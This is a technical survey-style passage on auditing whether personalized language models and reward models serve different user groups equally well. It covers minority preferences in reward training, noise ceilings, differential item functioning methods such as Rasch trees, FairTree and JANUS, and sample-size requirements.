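A steering target is often a list of percentages, such as the share of a group that agrees with each statement. A model can match every percentage and still misrepresent the group. Suppose half of group B want blunt, detailed feedback and the other half want gentle, brief feedback. The survey results are then 50% for bluntness and 50% for detail. A model that gives half the users blunt, brief feedback and the other half gentle, detailed feedback matches both figures, but no user gets the combination they want.

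*Beyond Marginal Distributions* (Williams, Weeber and colleagues, 2026) tests for this with 193 questions from the World Values Survey and ten groups, including Germans, women and conservatives. It compares two ways of steering the small model Phi-3 Mini, either telling it to answer as a member of the group or using a version trained on online posts from that group.

For eight of the ten groups, training brought the distribution of answers closer to the group's own than prompting did. The researchers then calculated how the average answers to each pair of questions varied together across the groups, and compared this pattern with the one in human answers.

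| Source of answers | Similarity to human pattern, single questions | Similarity to human pattern, topics |
|---|---|---|
| Trained versions | 0.090 | −0.018 |
| Prompted model | 0.158 | 0.240 |
| Random half of the human respondents, compared with the other half | 0.999 | 0.997 |

Prompting did slightly better here, but both methods were far from the human pattern. These correlations are calculated from the averages of ten groups, so they can't show whether the model combines answers as individuals do.

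Libovický (2026), in *On the Credibility of Evaluating LLMs using Survey Questions*, came closer to studying individuals by treating each of a model's repeated conversations as one respondent. A version of Mistral 7B best matched average American answers, coming about as close to them as some Western countries are to each other. But its answers were linked too rigidly. The correlations between them differed from the American ones by 1.62 on Libovický's measure, while no two of the national populations compared differed by more than 0.95. Both studies used small, older models, so current ones may do better, but the percentages alone would not show whether they do.

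A target for personalization should therefore keep each person's answers together. Agarwal and colleagues do this in part, by giving their generator a respondent's answers to related questions, such as the importance of family, work and leisure. But they handle each of 41 groups of questions separately, then pool 100 respondents to train one model for the whole country. The human evaluators in India, Brazil and Japan also judged which replies were more typical of their country's values, not which they wanted themselves. Because the model is steered towards a country, it may serve a user whose values are unusual there worse than before.

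### From abstract values to actual requests

Even an accurate and comparable profile may not show what a person wants in a given situation. For *Whose Values, Which Contexts, and What Signals?*, Yao, Hwang and colleagues (2026) recruited more than 700 people in China, Japan, South Korea and Singapore. The participants filled in the 21-item Portrait Values Questionnaire. They also chose realistic dilemmas that they considered important in their culture, ranked the values that should guide the answer, and wrote a response.

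The researchers took pairs of values that a participant had ranked differently in a dilemma and checked whether the participant's questionnaire answers ranked them in the same order. The orders matched about 53% of the time, compared with 50% expected by chance. Profiles from people with very different values did worse, so a person's own profile contains some information about their priorities, but very little.

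Value priorities change with the topic, so a single profile can't give the right order of values for every topic. On average across the four cultures, conformity had more weight than self-direction in questions of law, rights and social justice (0.201 against 0.153). In questions about personal life choices, self-direction had about three times the weight of conformity (0.361 against 0.115).

The 53% figure may understate how well profiles predict what people prioritize. A language model translated the participants' own value labels into Schwartz's ten values, and its mistakes would push the result towards chance. The participants also chose dilemmas in which values conflict, which are probably harder to predict than ordinary requests. But the questionnaire with the better record of comparability across countries predicted these priorities only weakly.

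Developers could instead infer values from the responses that people prefer. Yao and colleagues examined users' explanations of their preferences in an earlier collection of chatbot conversations about values and controversial subjects. Only 11.4% of the explanations mentioned agreement with the user's values, while 55.7% mentioned helpfulness. A value profile built from these choices would mostly reflect qualities other than the user's values, such as helpfulness.

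Yao and colleagues recommend asking people to rank the relevant values in each situation. An LLM judge found 95.3% of participants' written responses consistent with their rankings, and 84.5% still consistent after the researchers swapped the top two values. The ranking adds some information, but it usually leaves room for several different responses, so evaluators would also have to ask users what they want the assistant to do.

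If profiles predict users' wishes better in one group than in another, equal adherence scores could hide a gap in service. Suppose profiles predict which of two options a user wants 70% of the time in group A and 55% of the time in group B. A model that always follows the profile scores 100% on adherence in both groups, but it gives group A's users what they want 15 percentage points more often. To detect this, an auditor could ask a sample of users from each group what they want in the tested situations and compare their answers with their profiles.

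## Real gaps in service: users with uncommon preferences

If all five premises hold, a lower adherence score for group B reflects impact, meaning that the model really does serve B worse. One likely cause is that B's members want things that few other users want. They don't need to share a culture, a dialect or any other label. The group could be everyone who likes practical advice in rhyme.

### How common preferences dominate training

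Developers usually train personalized reward models by minimizing the Bradley–Terry loss

L = −(1/N) Σ log σ(r(x, h, y⁺) − r(x, h, y⁻))

Here y⁺ is the response the user preferred, y⁻ is the one they rejected, x is the request, and h is the model's information about the user, such as earlier choices. The sum covers all N choices by all users, and each choice counts equally.

Suppose ten users each compare a short answer with a long one. Nine prefer the short answer and one prefers the long one. Let m be the reward of the short answer minus that of the long one. A model that knows nothing about its users has to use the same m for everyone, so the loss is

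L = −0.9 log σ(m) − 0.1 log σ(−m)

This is lowest when σ(m) = 0.9, so m is about 2.2. The model then picks the short answer for all ten users, so it is right 90% of the time overall but never for the tenth user.

A personalized model could give each user a different m, but users share most of its parameters. Suppose m = s + d, where s is the same for everyone, d is an adjustment for one user, and both start at zero. In each training step, nine users' choices push s up and the tenth user's choice pushes it down, while only the tenth user's choice changes that user's d. With a step size of 1, the first step raises s to 0.4 and lowers the tenth user's d to −0.05. The model now predicts the nine users' preferences correctly, but the tenth user's m is 0.35, which still favours the short answer. That m takes more than 30 steps to become negative. Longer training would eventually make the predictions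 correct for all ten users, but developers often stop early to keep a model from memorizing its examples.

### A large gap among simulated users

*PAFO* (Zhao, Ni and colleagues, 2026) measured this effect on two datasets of simulated users and proposed a remedy. In Personal-LLM, 100 users rank responses by a weighted mix of ten existing reward models. The weights are so uneven that nearly every user in effect follows just one of the models. The minority are the 15 users whose choices the other users would share least often. In DSP, each of 500 users always prefers one of five writing styles. The academic style is the choice of 60% of users, the business style of 25%, and each of the three minority styles of 5%.

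The table shows how often each method gave the higher reward to the response the user preferred. GPO and P-RLHF are existing personalization methods. GPO learns to predict a user's preferences from a few examples, and P-RLHF learns a separate set of numbers to represent each user.

| Method | Personal-LLM, majority | Personal-LLM, minority | DSP, majority | DSP, minority |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Plain reward model | 87.88% | 56.67% | 78.76% | 31.47% |
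| GPO | 88.82% | 34.00% | 78.22% | 33.73% |
| P-RLHF | 89.29% | 70.33% | 78.40% | 69.67% |
| P-RLHF, extra weight on minority | 90.12% | 73.33% | 76.38% | 72.73% |
| PAFO | 91.06% | 75.00% | 78.72% | 74.47% |

PAFO starts with a reward model trained on all users and trains it further on each minority group's choices to produce a specialist for that group. It then trains a single model on all users' choices while also teaching it to match the relevant specialist's reward differences. Developers need group labels only during training. In one example, a simulated user who likes a literary style asked for three things needed for a successful job hunt. P-RLHF scored a rhyming answer 3.8 points below a plain numbered list, while PAFO scored it 0.7 points above.

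Zhao and colleagues aim for a Pareto improvement, meaning that at least one group gains and no group loses. On Personal-LLM, PAFO has the best results for both groups. On DSP, its majority accuracy is 0.04 percentage points below the plain reward model's, which is technically a loss but amounts to about four answers in 8,500. A more serious problem is that the majority figure pools different groups of users. If accuracy rose by 1 point for users of academic style and fell by 2.5 points for users of business style, the majority figure would hardly move. The published results don't separate the two, so they can't establish that no group lost.

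PAFO's advantage over giving minority users more weight is also uncertain. On Personal-LLM, it amounts to 5 of 300 test answers. Zhao and colleagues tried weights only from 1.1 to 1.3, but balancing the two sides in the example with ten users would take a weight of 9. The large gap in the plain model and in GPO is much clearer, but its size depends on how the researchers built the simulated populations.

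### Whether noisy choices could explain the gap

Low accuracy for minority users could have another explanation. If they choose less consistently than others, no model can predict their choices as well. Suppose a user has a settled preference in every pair but picks it only 80% of the time, perhaps through haste. Even a model with perfect knowledge of the user's preferences would then score 80%, which is that user's ceiling. If a model identifies the true preference with probability a and the ceiling is c, its expected accuracy is

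accuracy = a × c + (1 − a) × (1 − c)

If the model predicts the true preference more than half the time, noise of this kind pulls its accuracy towards 50% but never below it. GPO's 34% accuracy for minority users therefore can't come from noise, and the model must usually have predicted the opposite of what they wanted.

The simulated users' choices also contained no noise, and every user supplied the same number of them. When Zhao and colleagues trained P-RLHF further on minority choices alone, its minority accuracy reached 86.67% on Personal-LLM and 82.73% on DSP, so minority preferences could be learned at least that well. However, majority accuracy fell to 74.47% and 49.41%.

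Noise is harder to rule out with real users. *CommunityBench* (Lin and Wei, 2026) contains 12,149 test cases built from the votes of 6,919 Reddit communities. Seventeen language models were given a description of a community and about four comments on a post, and tried to pick the comment the community preferred. The best model was right 40% of the time, and accuracy was lower in communities with fewer subscribers.

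This fits the idea that models learn less about small groups. But small communities cast fewer votes, so a handful of early readers may decide which comment wins. Lin and Wei chose comments of differing popularity, which helps, but they had to estimate upvotes and downvotes because Reddit reveals only the difference. We can't tell from their data how much of the drop comes from the models rather than the votes.

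### Finding each group's ceiling

An auditor can estimate the ceiling by asking people to make the same choice twice. In *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* (2026), participants compared pairs of answers to questions they had previously asked ChatGPT. Three days later, ten of them judged 75 of these pairs again without seeing their earlier choices. They preferred the same answer 68.0% of the time. This rose to 73.9% when they had first called one answer much better and fell to 58.6% when they had called it slightly better.

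This agreement rate is not the ceiling itself. If a user picks the preferred answer with probability c each time, the two choices agree with probability

A = c² + (1 − c)²

For A = 0.68, c is 0.8. But the same agreement could come from a user who has a firm view on 36% of the pairs and chooses at random on the rest (0.36 + 0.64 / 2 = 0.68). The best possible accuracy for that user is 68%. In general, the ceiling lies between A and (1 + √(2A − 1)) / 2 if users' tastes haven't changed and they don't remember their first answers.

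For strong preferences, the ceiling is roughly 74% to 85%, an estimate based on only 46 repeated choices. The study's own reward model predicted 72.8% of these preferences. The paper describes this as close to the participants' consistency, but the model could still be up to 12 points short of the ceiling.

Comparing groups requires repeated choices from users in each group. Suppose group A's ceiling is 90% and group B's is 80%. A model that identifies the true preference 87.5% of the time in both groups will score 80% for A and 72.5% for B, so inconsistent choices account for the whole gap. If B's score were 60%, the model would identify B's true preferences only two-thirds of the time, and most of the gap would be real.

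Both groups should answer the audited probes more than once, because people's consistency depends on the question. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) analysed repeated moral choices by 404 people. Their answers were less stable in scenarios with more trade-offs, and people who took more features into account were less consistent. A group could therefore look unreliable because its members weigh more considerations.

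Removing inconsistent users is risky for the same reason. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (*RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, 2026) found that filtering out highly inconsistent raters reversed the majority's judgment of harm for 18.6% of prompts. They recommend consistency checks to find people who have no real preference to learn, but warn that these checks don't detect non-invariance. For example, a rater who always takes "helpful" to mean "informative" will answer consistently, even though the researchers meant something different by the word.

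### How much personalization can add

*When Personalization Meets Reality* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2025) defines the room for personalization as the gap between a generic model's accuracy and the user's own consistency. The paper compares eight methods on three datasets that differ in how much users disagree.

| Dataset | Users | Pairs with any disagreement | Pairs where at least 30% oppose the majority | How often each user agrees with the majority |
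|---|---|---|---|---|
| P-SOUPS | 6, simulated | 100% | 98% | 51–59% |
| TL;DR | 5 people rating summaries | 49% | 27% | 81–87% |
| Personal-LLM | 8 reward models | 87% | 16% | 33–93% |

The simulated users are perfectly consistent by design. The dataset has no repeated choices from the five people, so their ceilings are unknown. Dong and colleagues think human consistency is unlikely to exceed 0.9. If the ceiling is 90%, knowing each rater's own taste could improve on knowing the majority's preference by only 3 to 9 points. All but one of the methods performed about equally well on this dataset.

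Their version of Personal-LLM has one minority user, the eighth, who agrees with the majority 33% of the time. A generic reward model predicted this user's choices correctly 35% of the time. A personalized model that shares parameters between users reached 57%, and a separate model trained only on this user's choices reached 71%. Across all eight users, however, the shared model averaged 84% and the separate models 81%. A developer who chose the shared model for its higher average would lower accuracy for the eighth user by 14 percentage points.

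Separate models need a lot of data. Their average accuracy on this dataset rose from 74% with 1,000 training samples to 86% with 100,000, which is far more choices than most people will give a chatbot. GPO did much better with little data, reaching 83% for new users with 30 choices each, compared with 74% for the generic model.

### Fair use of group attributes

Personalization can also make a group's service worse than if the model had ignored what it knew about them. Suriyakumar, Ghassemi and Ustun (2022), in *When Personalization Harms Performance*, set out conditions for the fair use of group attributes such as age and sex. Let R_g be the expected error for group g, h_g the predictions personalized for that group, and h_0 a generic model trained without the attribute. Fair use requires that for every group g and every other group k,

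R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_0) and R_g(h_g) ≤ R_g(h_k)

Each group must do at least as well with its own predictions as with the generic model's or another group's. Otherwise, its members would do better to withhold their age or sex, or to lie about it.

Suriyakumar and colleagues tested medical prediction models on six datasets. In the standard setup, a logistic regression with a separate term for each attribute, at least one group had a statistically significant violation in error rate on four of the six datasets. In one example, adding age and sex to a model that screens for sleep apnea reduced overall training error from 20.4% to 19.4%, but raised the error from 19.3% to 21.9% for women over 60 and from 23.9% to 26.7% for men under 30.

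Such harm can arise because the model adds up separate effects. If being young and being female each raise the predicted risk, the model will give young women the highest predicted risk, even if their actual risk is low. A separate model for each group would avoid this but would have less data to learn from. Suriyakumar and colleagues found no technique that prevented violations everywhere. They suggest giving any harmed group the generic model's predictions instead.

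Personalized reward models can also be compared with a generic model. In the study by Zhao and colleagues, GPO lowered minority accuracy on Personal-LLM from 56.67% to 34.00%, while majority accuracy rose by about one point. In the study by Dong and colleagues, GPO raised the minority user's accuracy from 35% to 81% but lowered another user's from 82% to 46%. GPO and the generic model both averaged 72% over the eight users, so comparing the averages would miss both changes. Because the two studies found opposite effects on minority users, a method's results in one population are a poor guide to whom it will harm in another.

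More information about a user doesn't guarantee better predictions. Ma and colleagues found that giving general reward models raw user histories made them less accurate. Accuracy recovered, and often exceeded the original level, when another model first turned the history into a list of what the user would want from the answer.

*Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* reports a test with real people. For each question, a model wrote one answer with access to the participant's personal memories and one without. After quality checks, 821 judgements from 87 people remained.

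| Instruction to the model | Preferred the answer with memories | Preferred the answer without | No preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use memories only if they clearly help | 43.3% | 40.6% | 16.1% |
| Use memories where relevant | 38.7% | 41.9% | 19.4% |
| Use memories whenever possible | 34.6% | 49.3% | 16.2% |

The researchers selected questions where memories changed the answer substantially, so the figures don't describe everyday use. The results also depended on the model. Under the middle instruction, participants preferred GPT-5.2's and Claude Opus 5's answers with memories, but Gemini 3.1 Pro's answers without them.

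The study doesn't compare groups of users, so it can't show whether some gained while others lost. An audit of whether personalization serves groups equally well would need to ask users, because automatic scorers can be biased towards visible personalization. When participants strongly preferred one answer in a pair, they chose the one with memories 45.0% of the time, while a reward model with access to the memories selected it 81.1% of the time. An audit that relied on such a scorer could find a benefit for a group whose members would have preferred the generic answer.

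### Preferences that never enter the data

Giving minority users more weight only helps if their preferences are in the training data. People usually state preferences by choosing among a few responses written by a language model. If someone is grieving and wants an answer that affirms their faith, but all the responses are secular, the dataset will record the one they disliked least as their preference.

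*Cultivating Pluralism In Algorithmic Monoculture* (Zhang, Milli and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 15,000 people in the United States, France, Italy, Brazil and India to test how often this could happen. For everyday requests such as travel recommendations, participants chose among responses written to reflect different values. The researchers scored these choices on two dimensions from Inglehart and Welzel's work: traditional versus secular-rational values, and survival (economic and physical security) versus self-expression.

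People in every country varied widely on both dimensions. Yet when 21 language models answered the same requests in English, almost all their scores were on the secular and self-expressive side. Only 41% of the participants' scores fell in this range. Preferences that models rarely express can therefore be common among people.

Some of the variation between people may be noise. Each participant saw about 14 requests relevant to these dimensions, or about seven per dimension if evenly split. Someone choosing at random would get a score near the middle of the scale, outside the models' range. Without repeated choices, we can't tell how many of the remaining 59% firmly wanted something the models didn't offer.

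The lack of variety in the responses is clearer. When researchers sampled four responses from a model, as they would to collect preferences, on average only 15% of the sets included a traditional response and 30% included one reflecting survival values. Asking the model for four responses at once that "represent diverse values" raised these figures to 60% and 53%, so the models could write such responses but rarely did by default.

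Zhang and colleagues then trained models to favour each kind of value, using an LLM judge to choose the preferred responses. With ordinary sets of responses, the fine-tuned models beat the original ones only slightly more often than chance, even when the responses came from 21 different models. With the deliberately varied sets, they won about 70–90% of comparisons. The same judge chose the training examples and scored the results, so the experiment shows that varied responses make these preferences learnable, but not that people who hold them would be better served.

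The researchers used this method to collect Community Alignment, a dataset of 233,319 comparisons by 3,603 people in the same five countries. The median participant made 67 comparisons, compared with 19 in PRISM, an earlier dataset of diverse preferences. At least ten people compared responses to each of 2,582 prompts, so researchers can see how different people chose among the same responses. But even these varied sets of responses often lack a traditional one, so an adherence test built from them would often lack one too.

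## Finding failures in groups nobody named, and how many users that takes

All the tests described so far compare groups that an auditor chose in advance. Few auditors would think to include people who like practical advice in rhyme, or people over 60 who write very short messages. To find such groups, an auditor can search recorded traits, such as age or message length, for combinations with unusual results, or infer hidden groups from users' patterns of passes and fails.

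### Splitting users by recorded traits

A Rasch tree, named after the one-parameter IRT model, searches recorded traits for groups in which the probes have different difficulties. Zeileis (2024), in *Examining Exams Using Rasch Models and Assessment of Measurement Invariance*, describes the procedure, which for an adherence test would go as follows:

1. Fit a Rasch model to all users.
2. For each recorded trait, test whether the probes' difficulties change along it.
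3. If any result is significant after correcting for the number of traits, split the users on the trait with the smallest p-value. Put the split where two separate models fit the data best.
4. Repeat within each part until no result is significant or the parts become too small.

Zeileis applied this to a maths exam that 729 students at the University of Innsbruck took in two sessions, with similar but not identical questions. The tree first split the students by session. One question, on optimizing a quadratic function, was much harder in the second session, although both versions described a similar problem. The easier version had appeared in the previous semester's exam, so students may have practised with it.

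The tree then separated weaker from stronger students within each session. For the weaker students, all the questions were about equally hard. This may partly reflect guessing, which the Rasch model does not account for. With five options per question, a guess is right about 20% of the time however hard the question is.

Like other DIF tests, a Rasch tree misses anything that affects every probe alike, such as worse service throughout or a judge that is too strict. It also tests only one trait at a time. If a probe is harder for young women and older men and easier for everyone else, the differences can cancel out when age and gender are tested separately, so the tree may never make the first split.

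Different probes can also affect different groups. *Item focussed Trees for the Identification of Items in Differential Item Functioning* (Tutz and Berger, 2015) therefore grows a separate tree for each item. The tree for a probe about fasting could then split users by religion, and the tree for a probe about tone could split them by age.

Slice discovery looks for subsets of cases with unusually many errors, so it can find groups that the model serves worse on every probe. Programs such as SliceFinder and SliceLine search combinations of recorded traits. Slice discovery doesn't show why a slice has a low adherence score. The cause could be the model, hard probes or a strict judge.

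In *BehaviorBox*, Tjuatja and Neubig (2025) point out that searching recorded traits works only if somebody recorded the right ones. Their program instead groups words by numerical representations of the context they appear in, and finds contexts where one language model predicts text better than another. An auditor could group users' requests in a similar way, without demographic information.

Human judgement can help where such groupings are unclear. *Active Slice Discovery in Large Language Models* (Zhang, Wald and colleagues, 2025) tested a method that repeatedly picks the most informative cases and asks whether each belongs to a given slice. A simple classifier learned to recognize online comments about women or Christians from a few hundred labels. With fewer than 1,000 labels, it hardly improved on some slices defined by readers' reactions, such as sadness. Groups of users who share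 a taste but don't use similar words may be just as hard to find.

### Inferring hidden groups from passes and fails

Mixture IRT needs no recorded traits. It assumes that users belong to a few hidden classes and that a probe's difficulty can differ between classes. Fitting alternates between estimating the probes' difficulties in each class and estimating each user's probability of belonging to each class. Suppose a class contains 25% of users, and one user's pattern of passes and fails is six times as likely inside the class as outside it. The probability that this user belongs to the class is 0.25 × 6 / (0.25 × 6 + 0.75 × 1), or 67%.

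*DIF Analysis with Unknown Groups and Anchor Items* (2023) used such a model on a test in which some people may have run out of time. The model used only the answers and put 25.8% of test-takers in a second class, which the paper interprets as the people who had too little time for the last questions. Zeileis also fitted a two-class model to the first exam session without using any traits. The two classes, of 235 and 73 students, resembled the tree's stronger and weaker students, but the tree separated them better because it could use their earlier test results.

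Finding classes does not prove that any probe has DIF. Suppose the model serves most users well and a minority badly, and every probe works identically for both. A mixture with two classes will probably fit better than a model that assumes service quality follows a single bell curve, but only because it describes the spread of service quality better. In their review of DIF methods, Wallin and Huang suggest comparing three models:

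- a single class
- several classes that differ only in their levels
- several classes in which some items also have different parameters

There is evidence of differential item functioning (DIF) only if the model with different item parameters does better. *Latent Impact and Differential Item Functioning Analysis for Asymmetric IRT Models* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) found both impact and DIF between hidden classes in one dataset, but substantial impact and little DIF in another.

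Mixture models can miss failures too. Without known anchors, they have to assume that DIF is rare, as other methods do, and widespread DIF can then look like worse service. Small classes are hard to estimate, and different starting guesses can produce different classes. *A Regularised Latent-Class Item Response Model for Detecting Measurement Non-Invariance* (Wallin and Huang, 2026) therefore describes the classes as candidates whose meaning needs outside evidence. An auditor would have to interview a class's members or read their conversations to find out what they have in common.

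### FairTree step by step

Debelak (2026), in *FairTree*, adapts the tests used in Rasch trees to the errors of a machine learning model. An error is the model's output minus a trusted reference value, such as an automatic essay mark minus the correct mark. For an LLM judge, it could be the judge's rating of a response minus the user's own rating. The main version of FairTree works as follows:

1. Order the users by a trait such as age.
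2. Subtract the average error from each user's error.
3. Add up these centred errors from the first user to the last, and find where the running total is furthest from zero.
4. Divide that distance by the standard deviation of the errors times the square root of the number of users.
5. If the result exceeds 1.358, split the users at that point.
6. Repeat the procedure within both parts.

If errors have nothing to do with age, the running total drifts around zero and always ends there, and in a large sample the result exceeds 1.358 only 5% of the time. If the judge is too strict with older users, the total climbs steadily through the younger users and falls through the older ones.

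Suppose 12 users and a judge rate responses from 1 to 10. The average error is −1.

| User, youngest to oldest | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 | 11 | 12 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's rating minus user's | 0 | 0 | −1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | −2 | −2 | −2 | −1 | −2 | −2 |
| Centred error | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Running total | 1 | 2 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 4 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

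The running total peaks at 5 after the sixth user. The standard deviation is 0.913 and the square root of 12 is 3.464, so the result is 5 / (0.913 × 3.464) = 1.58. This exceeds 1.358, so the split comes between the sixth and seventh users. The judge's ratings are 0.17 points too low on average for the younger half and 1.83 points too low for the older half.

Twelve users are far too few for a real audit, because the cut-off is accurate only for large samples. The cut-off also has to rise when the auditor searches several traits. With five traits, a simple correction allows each test a 1% chance of a false alarm, which raises the cut-off to about 1.63. The split in the example would not be significant at that cut-off.

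FairTree also distinguishes bias, where the judge is consistently stricter with one group, from variance, where its errors are more erratic for one group. To test for variance, FairTree squares the centred errors and calculates a running total of the squares in the same way. If it has already found a difference in bias, it first subtracts each part's average error, since the shift would otherwise look like extra variance. In the example, the result for variance is only 0.39, so there is no sign that the judge is more erratic with older users.

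Debelak suggests that bias may require developers to change how they train the scorer, while variance often means they need more data from the group.

### How well FairTree works in simulations

Debelak simulated essay scoring with two equal groups and five yes-or-no traits, only one of which could affect the errors. The table shows how often each program flagged any trait when the groups' average errors were equal and when they differed by 0.2 points on a four-point scale.

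| Essays | FairTree, no difference | SliceLine, no difference | FairTree, 0.2 points | SliceLine, 0.2 points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 2.0% | 94.3% | 11.1% | 94.7% |
| 200 | 2.7% | 76.0% | 42.8% | 78.0% |
| 500 | 3.1% | 25.6% | 93.5% | 33.9% |
| 1,000 | 4.6% | 3.2% | 100% | 13.8% |

With 100 or 200 essays, SliceLine flagged a trait almost as often when there was no difference as when there was one. With 1,000, it raised few false alarms but missed most of the real differences. Debelak used a more sensitive setting for these tests because the default detected nothing. The comparison still favours FairTree somewhat, because SliceLine ranks suspicious slices and isn't designed to limit false alarms. It was also given only squared errors, which hardly reveal a small shift in the average.

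With 500 essays and a difference of 0.25 points, FairTree detected the problem in 91% of runs when the affected group had 100 members, but in only 32% when it had 50. It classified the problem correctly in 89% of runs with only bias, 83% with only variance and 80% with both.

The trait FairTree flags may not be the cause of the failure. In one simulation, the scorer penalized an essay topic that boys and girls chose at different rates. FairTree always flagged something, but it identified the topic as the cause in only 66% of runs. Dividing ages into brackets can also put the split at the wrong age. In a test on census data, Debelak added errors to the predictions for people under 25, but FairTree put the split at 35 when ages were in ten-year brackets.

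### What FairTree would need for adherence scores

FairTree requires a trusted value for every case, and adherence evaluations rarely have one. The user's own rating of the same response is the obvious choice. With those ratings, FairTree can find groups for which the judge is too strict, which tests premise three without naming the groups in advance.

This doesn't measure service quality. If the model ignores the preferences of users over 60, and both the judge and those users rate its responses 2 out of 10, the errors are all zero and FairTree finds nothing. To look for poor service, the auditor could calculate the running total from the users' ratings instead of the errors. A drop after age 60 could mean either worse service or a habit of giving lower ratings, so the auditor would still need vignettes or anchor probes to tell these apart.

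Pass-or-fail scores make it harder to tell bias from variance. Suppose the judge wrongly fails 10% of responses in group A and 30% in group B, and never wrongly passes one. The average error is −0.1 in A and −0.3 in B, and the variance is 0.09 in A and 0.21 in B. With enough data, FairTree will report both differences, even though the only difference in the judge's behavior is that it is stricter with B. The auditor should also average each user's errors before running the test, because the method treats cases as independent.

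### Why the worst group always looks bad

Suppose an auditor divides 1,600 users into 32 groups of 50 and scores one response per user. Even if the true pass rate is 80% in every group, the lowest-scoring group will score about 68% on average. Testing each group at the 5% level would give at least one false alarm about 81% of the time. A search through thousands of combinations will find even more extreme groups, so a low score in the worst group is not by itself evidence of a real failure.

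*Measurement Under Selection* (Repantis, Gawde and Singh, 2026) introduces JANUS, a two-stage audit procedure that addresses this problem. The auditor first fixes a list of yes-or-no properties, such as "the question is long", and splits the cases into a discovery set and a held-out set. For each property, JANUS calculates the error rate of cases with the property minus that of cases without it.

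To see what chance alone can produce, JANUS makes decoys by shuffling a property's yes and no labels among the discovery cases. It then chooses a threshold at which the estimated share of false findings is at most 10%. If there are L real properties and K decoys, and R properties and D decoys exceed the threshold, this share is

(L / K) × D / R

For example, with 10 properties and 200 decoys, six properties that exceed a threshold can go forward if at most 12 decoys also exceed it, since 10/200 × 12 / 6 = 0.1. JANUS confirms a property only if the difference in the held-out set has the same direction and is at least 10 percentage points.

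Repantis and colleagues first tested JANUS on 160 questions about linked tables, after deliberately making some of the questions harder. Claude Haiku 4.5 was wrong on 65% of questions that needed a long chain of lookups and on 7.5% of the others. JANUS confirmed this pattern, along with four closely related patterns and one unrelated one.

JANUS confirmed none of the properties it tested on samples from two public benchmarks. It tested seven on 150 questions from MuSiQue, which requires combining facts from several paragraphs, and 41 on 115 questions from LongBench v2, which tests the use of long documents. SliceLine found a slice of LongBench v2 with a 93% error rate, but a search over many slices could produce one like that by chance.

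A separate analysis of LongBench v2 shows how much a search can overstate a difference. Of 34 properties, 20 had error-rate differences of at least 10 points in the discovery set, but only one of these exceeded the decoy threshold. Questions dense with names and similar phrases had an error rate 36 points lower than other questions. In the held-out set, that difference was 5 points.

Finding nothing on the benchmarks doesn't mean errors were spread evenly. In simulations with the same sample sizes, JANUS confirmed a real difference of 5 to 15 points in less than 10% of runs. It reached about 80% of runs only when the difference was 36 to 37 points with the MuSiQue sample and 46 to 47 points with the LongBench v2 sample.

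The held-out check seems more useful than the decoys. When Repantis and colleagues shuffled the errors so that no real pattern remained, JANUS still confirmed at least one pattern in 8.5% of runs with the LongBench v2 setup. Combining the same held-out check with the Benjamini–Hochberg procedure, a standard correction for testing many hypotheses, reduced this rate to 1.4%. An auditor can therefore use the standard correction and check the findings on held-out users.

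### How many users an audit needs

To detect a difference between two pass rates p₁ and p₂, the usual approximation for the number of users per group is

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

The value 1.96 corresponds to a 5% significance level and 0.84 to 80% power, meaning an 80% chance of detecting the difference. Detecting a difference between rates of 80% and 75% therefore takes about 1,090 users per group, with one scored response each.

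Five yes-or-no traits create 32 groups, so the audit would need about 35,000 users. If one group is compared with each of the other 31, correcting for the number of comparisons raises this to about 71,000. Comparing each group with everyone else takes fewer users, about 600 per group before any correction. But real groups differ in size. If a combination of traits occurs in 0.5% of users, a random sample would need 120,000 people to include 600 people with that combination. Recruiting members of rare groups directly is much more efficient.

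Asking each user to try many prompts is cheaper than recruiting more users, but the benefit is limited because one user's results resemble each other. If each user tries m prompts and the correlation between one user's results is ρ, the test requires 1 + (m − 1)ρ times as many responses as it would if all results were independent. The table assumes ρ = 0.2.

| Prompts per user | Users needed per group | Responses per group |
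|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1,090 | 1,090 |
| 5 | 392 | 1,960 |
| 20 | 262 | 5,240 |
| 100 | 227 | 22,700 |

Even with unlimited prompts, the audit would need 218 users per group. Using 20 prompts instead of one greatly reduces the number of users needed, but going from 20 to 100 reduces it by only 35 per group. More prompts don't help detect DIF in a particular probe, since each user usually takes that probe only once.

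### A limit that applies to every test

Some audits are too small for any statistical test to give a reliable answer. *When Machine Learning Gets Personal* (Cornelis, Bernárdez and colleagues, 2025) proves a lower bound on the error of tests for whether personalization benefits every group. Benefiting every group is part of the fair use condition from the previous section.

The test must choose between two possibilities. Either at least one group gains nothing from personalization, or every group gains at least ε on average. With k yes-or-no traits, there are d = 2^k groups, and group j has m_j users. In the worst case, every possible test has an error of at least

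½ × [1 − (1 / (2√d)) × √((1/d) Σ_j E^(m_j) − 1)]

The error is the average of the false alarm rate and the rate of missed benefits, so random guessing gives 50%. E depends on how much the benefit varies between users. Let B be one user's benefit, p its distribution when the average benefit is zero, and p_ε its distribution when the average is ε. E is the average of p_ε(B) / p(B) when B follows p_ε.

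The bound assumes that both possibilities are equally likely beforehand, that users are independent and that the distribution of B is known. It ignores average benefits between zero and ε. For results that are either right or wrong, Cornelis and colleagues use E = 1 + ε². In an audit with 1,000 users and five traits, each group has about 31 members. For a benefit of 5 percentage points, the bound is 48.7%, so no test can do much better than guessing in the worst case.

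The table shows how many users it takes to reduce the bound to 25% for the same benefit.

| Yes-or-no traits | Groups | Users per group | Users in total |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 440 | 880 |
| 3 | 8 | 880 | 7,040 |
| 5 | 32 | 1,400 | 44,800 |

These are minimum requirements, because a lower bound of 25% on the error doesn't guarantee that any test achieves it. They can also be too pessimistic for a particular system, because the value of E corresponds to personalization changing every user's result, for better or worse. If it changed the result for only a fifth of users, groups about a fifth as large would reduce the bound to 25%.

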